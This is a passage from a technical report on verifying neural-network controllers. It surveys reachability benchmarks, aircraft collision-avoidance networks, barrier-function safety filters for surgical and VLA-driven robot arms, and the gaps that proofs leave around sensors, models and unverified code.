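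The docking task has only four state variables and simpler equations, but no tool solved it. A spacecraft approaching another must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds, and the limit falls as the distance shrinks. Simulated runs looked stable, yet CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The margin for error is also small. The fastest permitted starting speed, about 0.396 m/s, is within 2% of the limit at the closest starting point, so even a slightly loose enclosure exceeds it. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

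Frequent control steps also make verification difficult. In the CartPole benchmark, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds and the network issues a command every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps. CORA was the only tool to prove anything about this benchmark, and only after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which left less than 3% of the original volume.

Disproving a property can be much quicker than proving it, because one run that violates it is enough. The airplane broke its limits within seven control steps when it started from the highest permitted value of every variable. CORA looks for such runs by simulation and then repeats them with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

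The single-pendulum benchmark shows how much a verdict can depend on the model. In the benchmark, the network holds each command for 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the pendulum meets its specification. Immrax's developers assumed that the network adjusts its command continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum misses the target range. Akinwande and colleagues instead approximated the motion in steps of 0.05 seconds and also found a violation in simulation. They tested six tools on these discrete-time versions of the benchmarks, and none solved the quadrotor or the docking task. Immrax's result is less clear on the attitude-control benchmark, in which a network steers a rotating body, because Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in their table but write in the text that the tool proved the property.

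*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before and added a fifth tool, NNV. The list of solved problems barely changed. The main improvement was that JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

The navigation benchmark compares two ways of training a network of the same size. A small robot must drive around an obstacle and be inside a goal region after six seconds. The developers trained one network by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour in individual simulated states. They trained the other by representing the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusting the weights using the whole set.

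CORA verified the second network in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the first. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640, and JuliaReach could verify only the second network. These differences are much larger than most differences between tools, which suggests that training can matter as much as the choice of verifier.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a way to run the verifier during training. Each iteration computes enclosures with CROWN and penalises the controller if they are large or far from the goal. In one experiment, a simple linear controller trained this way avoided the obstacles in every sampled run, but its enclosure still overlapped one. A neural network trained the same way had an enclosure tight enough to pass verification. Without the penalty on size, controllers often seemed safe in sampled runs but were difficult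 to prove safe.

Controllers that work from camera images are harder to treat this way because the error grows with every layer of a large network. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) avoids part of the problem by freezing the first part of the controller, which compresses its input to a few numbers. The training uses sets only in the small network that turns those numbers into movements. The guarantee holds with a stated probability, so it is weaker than a proof that covers every case.

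### Collision avoidance in the air

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine small neural networks, one for each piece of advice the system could have given previously. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, the pilot's aircraft is 129 to 133 ft above another aircraft and descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The two aircraft will overlap horizontally in 25 seconds. The specification requires a vertical gap of more than 100 ft at each of the next ten one-second steps.

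Pilots following the same advice can accelerate more or less sharply, and the specification covers every permitted acceleration. But to simplify the problem, the tools checked the system under two fixed assumptions about the pilot.

| Initial descent | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
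| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same results on all eight cases, and JuliaReach matched them on the four it was run on. At 22.5 ft/s, safety therefore depends on how the pilot responds. Even the proof at 19.5 ft/s doesn't cover every pilot, because an acceleration that seems harmless now could lead to worse advice later. A breach of the 100 ft limit is not yet a near-collision, because at the tenth step the aircraft still have 15 seconds before they overlap horizontally.

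*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, the related system that advises on turns, and did find near-collisions. In these, the aircraft came within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation. They occurred even under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, advice followed instantly, and another aircraft flying straight at a constant speed.

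Bak and Tran divided the near-collision states into about 1.27 million pieces and worked backwards from each, computing which states could have led to it one second earlier, then one second before that, and so on. If this led back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, they had found a complete path to a near-collision. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid so that a program could run the networks on every possible rounded input instead of bounding their outputs. They then replayed each dangerous path on the original networks without rounding.

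The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast one came into range, but that was too late to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already leaving the other's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, when the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180° to 180°.

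Researchers have used verifiers to prove many properties of these networks, but none of the proofs rules out such paths. Some of the paths would also have been hard to find by random testing. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With the aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters.

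A proof that took 32 minutes rules out near-collisions for part of the operating range, when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. However, it applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, with the distance checked only once a second. At 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the original networks again allowed a near-collision.

### A gliding drone

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) starts from an application rather than a competition benchmark, which is chosen partly so that tools can attempt it. The paper studies centimetre-scale drones that are shaped like the gliding seeds of the Javan cucumber and could carry weather or pollution sensors. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass, and a neural network with only 11 hidden neurons sets the size of the shift. The goal was to keep the drone close to a straight,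 sloping path.

The network was tiny, but the equations for lift, drag and rotation contain far more nonlinear terms than any ARCH-COMP benchmark, and CORA couldn't process them until Kessler and colleagues simplified them. Even then, the enclosures tended to grow exponentially after a few steps, so the researchers had to split the starting set and use time steps of 0.01 seconds. Some calculations took more than eight hours.

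The researchers also had to restrict the starting set severely. The drone's starting height could vary, but its other five state variables had to take exact values, because allowing several to vary made the enclosures grow uncontrollably. Under these conditions, CORA proved that one network, which the researchers had trained to resist small changes in its inputs, brings the drone to within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds. The proof failed for a network with ordinary training, although the researchers caution that the two networks may also have differed in how well they had learned the task.

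Checking the network alone helped little. One property required the network to pitch the drone down whenever it was more than a certain distance above the path. For the more robust network, a verifier could prove this only for distances of at least 30 units, which Kessler and colleagues consider too large to be useful. Their model also limited motion to two dimensions and left out turbulence.

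## Safety certificates and verified layers that override a learned controller

Reachability proofs cover only a fixed period, but a surgical arm may work for hours. A certificate can provide a proof with no time limit. It consists of a function that assigns a number to every state of the system and a proof that this number can change only in harmless ways. The verifier checks the change from each state once and does not have to follow the motion over time.

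### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state, as when an arm returns to its set position after a nudge. Li and colleagues give conditions for a closed loop that moves in discrete steps. Let x* be the target, S a set of states that the system can't leave, and κ a number between 0 and 1. The function V must satisfy

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

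V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S

V behaves like energy that drains away. With κ = 0.1, it loses at least a tenth of its value at each step and is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. V is zero only at the target, so the state approaches the target as V falls toward zero.

V also defines the set S. An engineer picks a box of states and a level ρ, and S is the part of the box where V is below ρ. Because V never rises, no step from S can take it above ρ, so the verifier only has to add a check that no step from S leaves the box. One pass over the box then proves that a robot starting in S stays there for any number of steps.

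A barrier function proves that a system avoids certain states. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use conditions equivalent to these:

h(x) ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state

h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state

dh/dt > 0 wherever h(x) = 0

A run can become unsafe only if h falls through 0. Since h is rising wherever it equals 0, this can't happen, however long the system operates.

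Li and colleagues use a version that restrains h earlier:

dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. h can fall quickly while it is large, but only more and more slowly as it nears 0. At time t, h is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, and that bound is never negative.

These conditions apply to a closed loop with a particular controller. A control barrier function requires only that, in every state with h ≥ 0, the motors can deliver at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Any controller is then safe to use, as long as something ensures that its commands satisfy the inequality.

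### Learning a certificate

Engineers can sometimes take a certificate from physics, for example by starting from the energy of a pendulum. For less familiar systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as V or h. Training makes the conditions hold at the sampled states, which proves nothing about the states in between, so a verifier has to check the result. The usual procedure is a loop:

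1. Train a candidate until it satisfies the conditions at all the sampled states.
2. Search the whole state space for a state where a condition fails.
3. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop. Otherwise, add the failing state to the samples and train again.

The training doesn't have to be reliable, because a bad candidate certificate fails the check. The candidate can even come from a language model, as in *LLM2Cert* (2026), which verifies it with either Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together.

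Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared programs on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, running each ten times from different random weights. On a linear system with eight variables, a program called FOSSIL needed 17 rounds of training and checking on average, took 48 seconds, and found a certificate in eight of the ten runs. Their own method merges the two steps by computing the training error over whole sets of states, so an error of zero is a proof. It succeeded in every run on all 13 systems and took one second on average on the eight-variable system.

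It was not always faster. On a two-variable system with exponential terms, it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds. The perfect success rate also depended on matching the network to the system. In a separate comparison, the simplest of three network designs never produced a certificate for the same system. None of the 13 systems includes a learned controller, because their equations are all fixed formulas.

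Li and colleagues also recommend using the verifier's bounds during training. They report that a controller trained this way for a drone in two dimensions was five times faster to verify than one trained with the counterexample loop. They say the loop often needs a carefully chosen starting point.

The check is harder than those in VNN-COMP because it involves the network's slope as well as its output. To find dh/dt, the verifier multiplies the slope of h by the equations of motion. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues extended CROWN's linear bounds to the slope in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). Their program divides the state space into triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions) and splits those where the bounds are too loose.

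It verified all six test networks on an old consumer graphics card. The smaller networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the largest had layers of 128, 256 and 128. It took 1.7 seconds on one network, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear problems. dReal ran out of time on two others, including the largest. Network size was again a poor predictor of verification time. The largest network took 145 seconds, but one of the small ones took 36 minutes and required three million pieces.

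ReLU networks pose an extra problem because their slope jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when such a network is a valid certificate, so one algorithm can prove or refute a candidate.

### A braking rule for the instrument

For the instrument approaching tissue, no training is necessary. An arm that brakes at 200 mm/s² from speed v travels another v²/(2·200) mm before it stops. Subtracting this from the distance to the tissue gives

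h = d − v²/(2·200) = d − v²/400

Here h is the gap that would remain if the arm braked fully from now on. If h is at least 0, d is too, so an arm that keeps h at or above 0 obeys the rule given at the start of the report.

Let b be the braking, between 0 and 200 mm/s². The distance falls at the rate v, and the speed falls at the rate b, so

dh/dt = −v + vb/200

Now choose α = 5, which means that h may fall no faster than 5h per second. The inequality −v + vb/200 ≥ −5h rearranges to

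b ≥ 200(1 − 5h/v)

Full braking makes dh/dt 0, which satisfies the inequality whenever h ≥ 0. The arm always has a permitted command, so h is a control barrier function. The table shows the least braking the rule permits.

| Distance d (mm) | Speed v (mm/s) | h (mm) | Least braking (mm/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 150 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.75 | 125 |

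The third row matches the collision in the last section, where the network braked at only 80 mm/s². A safety filter that applies this rule would raise the braking to 150 mm/s² and prevent the collision.

The arm holds each command for 0.05 seconds, whereas the inequality assumes continuous adjustment. The difference does no harm here because, by the equations of motion, h falls by at most 25% over each step while the tip is approaching. In other systems, a command that is safe when issued can become unsafe before the next one.

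The value of α determines how early the arm slows down. At a distance of 3 mm and a speed of 20 mm/s, the rule would require braking of 180 mm/s² with α = 1 and none with α = 20. The middle value still allows the robot to do its job. A policy that tried to keep moving at 20 mm/s from 5 mm away would come within 2 mm of the tissue in less than 0.3 seconds.

### Switching, blocking and adjusting

Engineers use three main designs for a verified layer around a learned controller. In each, the proof covers a small component and assumes the policy may issue any command, so the size of the policy doesn't affect the proof. To compare the designs, suppose the tip is 1.5 mm from the tissue and moving at 20 mm/s, which makes h = 0.5, and the policy commands it to continue without braking.

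The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, switches to a simple backup controller. For the instrument, the backup is full braking. The switch has to happen before one more command from the policy could make h negative, while braking can still prevent that. At 20 mm/s, a step without braking reduces h by 1 mm, so the switch happens whenever h is below 1 mm. The arm is therefore already braking at 200 mm/s² when the tip is 1.5 mm away.

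The proof for a Simplex system shows that the backup controller will keep the plant safe if it takes over in any state where the switch can hand it control. Engineers still have to trust the switch, the backup, the sensors and the model of the plant. The learned policy runs without interference until the switch acts, and the robot then loses all of the policy's skill. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the policy, and a poor rule can make the robot alternate between the two controllers.

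A shield blocks individual actions, so it suits policies that choose from a short list. Suppose the instrument's policy can choose not to brake, or to brake at 100 or 200 mm/s². Without braking, h would be −0.5 after one step, so the shield blocks that action. Braking at 100 mm/s² would leave h at about 0.06, and braking at 200 mm/s² would leave it at 0.5, so the shield allows both.

Designers usually compute a shield in advance on a model with finitely many states. They prove that every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action, so the robot never runs out of safe choices. The guarantee depends on that model, including how it rounds real distances and speeds to a grid. A plain grid suits only systems with few variables. Blocking an action reduces performance only slightly if the policy's next choice is nearly as good. But it can also put the robot in situations that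 never occurred in training.

At every step, a barrier-function filter adjusts the policy's command to the closest one that satisfies the inequality, which here means braking at 175 mm/s². If there are many joints and obstacles, each adds an inequality, and the computer solves a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, usually in milliseconds.

The filter makes the smallest change that its inequality allows, which isn't always the smallest safe change. In the example, it brakes harder than the shield, which brakes at 100 mm/s², because α = 5 makes the arm slow down early. With α = 20, the filter would also brake at 100 mm/s².

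For a filter, engineers prove that a permitted command exists in every state with h ≥ 0 and that such commands keep h from becoming negative. They must trust the equations of motion, the assumed braking power and the program that solves the optimisation. All three designs also depend on the measured distance, so a sensor that reads too high can make any of them fail. The filter's typical drawback is that the robot gets stuck because the policy keeps steering it towards a place the filter won't let it enter. With several obstacles, the inequalities can also conflict, leaving no permitted command.

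### Checking a network against a control envelope

An override is unnecessary if engineers can prove that the network never issues an unsafe command. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method for proving this, called VerSAILLE. It relies on a control envelope, which defines the set of commands allowed in each state.

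Their running example is a car that follows another car on a straight road. The envelope always allows full braking, and it allows other accelerations when the gap and the relative speed meet certain conditions. The method then has three steps:

1. Prove that any controller that stays within the envelope avoids a collision forever. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can reason about programs whose decisions alternate with motion described by differential equations. A proof program called KeYmaera X checks it.
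2. Derive from that proof a formula that describes which accelerations the envelope allows for a given gap and speed.
3. Verify that the network's output satisfies the formula in every state that the safety proof covers.

Only the last step involves the network, and that step concerns a single command. The computationally demanding reasoning about motion over time is already complete, so the verifier does not have to compute reachable sets. For the instrument, the corresponding formula would require h to stay at or above 0 until the next command.

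Such formulas contain squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace each curved boundary with straight pieces and pass the simplified problems to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, an SMT solver checks it against the original formula. This exact check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within each region where no ReLU switches, so only the network's few inputs remain as unknowns. Their program also groups the cases to avoid analysing the same inputs repeatedly. In the aircraft study below, grouping left about 19,000 separate problems, whereas a simple expansion of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

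The main experiment checked VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each. The program proved that two of them, used when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", never give advice that leads to a near-collision from a state the safety proof covers. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" proof needed the exact check, because the straight-line approximation alone gave false counterexamples.

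The other six networks were unsafe. For each, the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples, which took about four to five and a half hours. In one case, the pilot had received advice to climb, but the network then advised a descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

These proofs cover unlimited time, unlike the ten-second VerticalCAS proofs in ARCH-COMP, but they assume the other aircraft flies level. When that aircraft could climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advice.

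In a smaller study of the car-following example, the program took 47 to 300 seconds to either verify a network or list all its counterexamples. For an airship steering in gusty wind, a controller that had performed very well on average was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

VerSAILLE does not reduce the network's performance because it does not intervene while the robot is operating. However, engineers must first find an envelope and prove it safe. If the envelope is cautious, a network can fail verification even though it would never have caused an accident. When a network fails, engineers can retrain it on the regions where it failed, or check its commands against the verification formula during operation and override any that violate it.

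### Filters around vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action models are far larger than these networks, so researchers build filters around them instead. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) tested a filter around π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, without retraining the policy.

At the start of a task, a model that processes images and text identifies an object the arm should avoid. A detector finds the object in the camera images, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each of the five has a barrier function that measures its distance from the object, and the filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies all five inequalities. As the object moves, the software tracks it in the video and shifts the object's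 ellipsoid.

The simulated tests had six conditions, one with a stationary object and five with different movements. Each condition had 624 runs.

| Average over the six conditions | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Object disturbed by more than 1 mm | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Simulator recorded contact between robot and object | 53.85% | 13.17% |
| Task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Task completed without disturbing the object | 29.35% | 50.43% |

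The filter more than halved collisions, apparently with little reduction in completed tasks, but the remaining 27% is far more than the term "barrier function" might suggest. The guarantee assumes a stationary object, exact positions and continuous adjustment, and the tests violated all three assumptions. The elbow and upper arm also had no ellipsoids. If no command satisfied every inequality, the software had no verified backup and carried out the policy's original command.

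Imperfect vision explains only part of the gap. In the condition where the object moved furthest, the arm disturbed it in 46% of runs without the filter and 22% with it. When the researchers gave the filter the object's exact shape and motion, the rate was still 18%.

In other tests with stationary objects, with five ellipsoids and no tracking, the filter raised the share of runs in which the robot avoided the object but failed at its task from 1.5% to 21.9%. Agarwal and Raghunathan also tried the filter on a small physical arm while a person carried the object across its path. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

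*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes software that protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. The software uses depth measurements to map which parts of the workspace are occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation to obtain a smooth function that is 0 on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. This function serves as h, and the software recomputes it as the scene changes.

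In 1,600 simulated runs with π0.5, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task completion rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, partly because collisions had been ending some tasks. But in tests with different target objects, completion fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some failures occurred when the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

The whole-arm filter prevented more collisions but did not help the robot complete more tasks safely. An earlier filter that covers only the end of the arm avoided collisions in 73.0% of the same runs, and the robot completed the task safely in 54.4%, compared with 52.1% for the whole-arm version. When Wilkinson and colleagues left out the held object, the share of runs without a collision fell sharply, to 76.7%.

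These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Agarwal and Raghunathan, who counted collisions differently and used moving objects. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested their filter on noise-free depth measurements from the simulator. They showed the system working on a real arm while a person and a ball entered its workspace, but reported no failure rate for the real arm.

Both filters handle geometry, but many hazards are harder to express as a distance. An alternative is to train the filter to follow instructions given in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports fewer collisions with this approach, though the versions that relied on camera images still collided often when grabbing or wiping. A learned filter also lacks the main advantage of the design, which is that the component people have to trust is simple enough to verify.

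### Robots that cannot simply stop

The instrument's filter works because full braking always leads to a safe state. Many safety systems for industrial robots similarly rely on stopping being safe. When a person enters the work area, the robot stops and, depending on the type of stop, cuts power to its motors. A fixed arm then holds its position with mechanical brakes.

A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts power can make it fall. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 joules, and the robot may land on the person the stop was meant to protect. The backup therefore has to be another controller that slows the robot down, steps to keep its balance and perhaps makes it kneel. Engineers must then prove properties of that controller, which is much harder than proving that brakes hold.

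Such a proof might, for example, treat the robot as a mass at a constant height z on a weightless leg. If the robot moves at speed s, it can come to rest by placing its foot a distance s√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the distance is 0.15 m. A robot that can reach 0.4 m ahead could therefore stop in one step from speeds up to about 1.3 m/s. The difference between its reach and the required distance could serve as h. But this model assumes firm, empty floor where the foot lands, and a person standing close by may be in that spot.

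In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) still had only a working draft of ISO 25785-1, its standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. That year, a study group at the engineering association IEEE called for agreed ways to measure and test a humanoid's stability. In early commercial use, Agility Robotics kept its humanoid Digit in work areas separated from people, which protects them if the robot falls but does not prevent falls.

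In surgery, a stopped arm can be dangerous because the patient keeps moving. Suppose breathing pushes the tissue towards the instrument at 10 mm/s. The distance now shrinks at v + 10, and the rule becomes

−v − 10 + vb/200 ≥ −5h

At a distance of 3 mm and a speed of 20 mm/s, the minimum permitted braking rises from 100 to 200 mm/s², which is the most the arm can deliver. If the arm is at rest, v is 0 and braking has no effect. The inequality then fails as soon as the tissue is less than 2 mm away, and the only way to avoid contact is to pull the instrument back. A filter for moving tissue therefore needs a different h that accounts for how quickly the arm can retreat and whether the path behind it is clear.

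Pulling back isn't always safe either, because the instrument may be holding a bleeding vessel closed or gripping tissue that would tear. If it is cutting with electric current, the backup should switch the current off before doing anything else. In the rabbit experiments, a surgeon stood ready to take over, so an automatic stop could leave the next decision to the surgeon. A robot without that help would have to choose its backup based on the phase of the operation, and the network in those experiments usually misidentified the phase in live animals.

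## What a proof leaves out

The braking rule keeps the instrument off the tissue only if the arm brakes as the equations predict, the rule covers the harms that matter, the measured distance is right, and the computer runs the filter as its designers intended. Any of these conditions can fail even when the proof is correct.

### When the equations are wrong

The equations for the instrument leave out the delay before an arm responds. The arms in the rabbit experiments have a delay of 85 milliseconds, so a tip moving at 20 mm/s would travel 1.7 mm before it started to brake. At this speed, the rule allows the tip to be as close as 1 mm to the tissue, which is exactly its stopping distance without a delay. With the delay, a tip at that distance would need 2.7 mm to stop and would end up 1.7 mm inside the tissue.

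An engineer who knows about the delay can subtract a further 0.085v from h and prove the new rule. The arm then has to approach more slowly. At a distance of 3 mm and a speed of 20 mm/s, h falls from 2 mm to 0.3 mm.

Friction and wear are harder to handle because they change over the robot's life. If a worn arm can brake at only 150 mm/s² instead of 200, the tip in the same example needs 1.33 mm to stop and goes a third of a millimetre too far. A proof can allow for this by assuming only that the maximum braking lies between 150 and 200 mm/s². Such a model is an over-approximation: it includes everything the real arm can do, along with some behaviour that never occurs. The proof then holds for the real arm as long as its braking stays in that range, which only measurements can show.

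Contact with soft material is particularly hard to put into equations. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough to beat most human players, but its error has no proven limit. Tissue is even harder to model, since its stiffness differs between patients and changes as the instrument cuts it.

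People are even harder to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for each one. The set is hard to choose. If it contains everything a surgeon could physically do, it includes pushing the instrument into the tissue, and no proof can succeed, but if it contains only sensible behaviour, the proof doesn't cover a surgeon who slips. The right set can also change. For example, the paper mentions that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

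### Harms missing from the specification

"Do not injure the patient" has no agreed formula. Surgeons must injure patients to operate, so a formula would have to distinguish the cut that removes the appendix from a similar cut that opens the bowel beside it.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. For surgery, that would require models of the operation, the recovery and how the patient would have fared without the operation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are both hard to define formally in general, though engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting.

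Engineers represent harm with quantities such as distance, speed and force, which don't capture every kind of harm. The rule d ≥ 0 concerns only the tip of the instrument, so the robot can satisfy it while the instrument's shaft presses on the liver, or while the arm waits and a vessel bleeds. An engineer can add a formula for each of these once someone has thought of it, but a verifier can't identify missing formulas because it checks only the ones it receives.

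Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few easily formalised properties, like the rule for the instrument, are at level 3.

People can misunderstand even a simple safety requirement while working together to write it. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how requirements are written at the European particle physics laboratory, where researchers have tried neural networks for tasks such as regulating a cooling tower. A safety engineer identifies the risk, a control engineer turns it into a requirement such as a maximum temperature, and a specialist in formal methods writes the requirement in logic. The three have different training and use different terms, which often leads to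 misunderstandings, and they may need several rounds to arrive at a valid formula. A surgical robot would need a surgeon in the discussion too. Many verification tools add to the difficulty by accepting only the kinds of requirement common in the field they came from.

### Knowing where the tissue is

Suppose the sensor on the instrument always reads 2 mm too high. When the tip touches the tissue, the filter receives a distance of 2 mm and lets the arm continue. Although the filter works as designed, the arm comes to rest at a measured distance of 0 with the tip 2 mm into the tissue.

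If engineers know that the error is never more than e millimetres in either direction, they can subtract e from every measurement. The tip then stops at a measured distance of e, so the true distance is between 0 and 2e. This restores safety but makes the robot less useful. The second formula for the instrument required the tip to come within 2 mm of the tissue, and the arm is guaranteed to do that only if e is below 1. With e = 2, a sensor that read 2 mm too low would stop the arm 4 mm away.

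Engineers can find a constant error by calibrating the sensor. Errors in camera-based measurements depend on what is in the image, such as smoke, blood or unusual anatomy, so a limit they never exceed is much harder to find.

To prove anything about a network that processes images, a verifier needs a precise description of the possible inputs. For ACAS Xu, five ranges were enough. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can write down conditions on those numbers that are true of exactly the images containing a blood vessel, because such conditions would already be a perfect vessel detector. Local robustness proofs avoid this problem by covering only images very close to a given one.

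In 2021, Everett listed realistic data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, among the field's open problems. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks of 2026 still did not include such data.

Researchers have tried to get round the problem by modelling the camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to generate a plausible image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers representing other variation between images. Joining the two networks reduced the verifier's inputs to a handful. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The proof applies only to images that the second network can generate, so they also measured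 how well those images cover the plausible ones.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, left images out of the proof. For each true position of a vehicle, they worked out a set of estimates and proved that the vehicle is safe whenever the vision system's estimates stay inside these sets. They then measured how often the real system's estimates did so for a lane-keeping car and an agricultural robot, and examined how conditions such as lighting and road surface affected the result. They consider formally proving that the real system stays inside the sets to be well beyond available techniques.

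A barrier function can account for measurement error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) strengthens the barrier inequality so that it holds for every state consistent with the measurement, given a limit on the error. The method worked on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The proof applies only if the error stays within the limit.

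All three methods reduce a question about images to a simpler one about the size of the error or the coverage of a model. Answering it still takes data, and the answer may not hold in conditions the data didn't include.

Using several sensors can make large errors rarer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1 in n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1 in n². Two independent sensors that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million. But sensors inside the body are rarely independent. Smoke from the cutting current can block the view of two cameras at once, so a second camera adds less protection than a different kind of sensor, such as a force sensor.

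### Bugs around the verified part

A proof also relies on software it doesn't cover. The best evidence on how this goes wrong comes from outside robotics. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate data across several computers. The developers of each had proved its core correct. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

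None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other software. In one system, this code relied on the network never delivering the same packet twice, but real networks sometimes do. Three more bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers built a testing tool for these weak points that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

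The study suggests that proofs work well within their scope and that developers should concentrate their tests on the interfaces between verified code and the rest of the system. A robot has more of these interfaces than a database because its verified filter has to exchange data with sensors, motor drives and often a separate computer that runs the learned policy.

Programmers also rely on compilers, which translate their code into processor instructions. If a proof covers only the original code, a compiler bug can make the running program behave differently from what was proved. One remedy is to prove properties of the compiled program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program running on x86, the processor family in most PCs. A compiler bug can't invalidate such a proof, and the method works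 for any programming language. The proof still requires an accurate mathematical description of the processor, and it doesn't cover a chip that has a manufacturing defect or overheats.

### Software proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and a 200,000-line proof.

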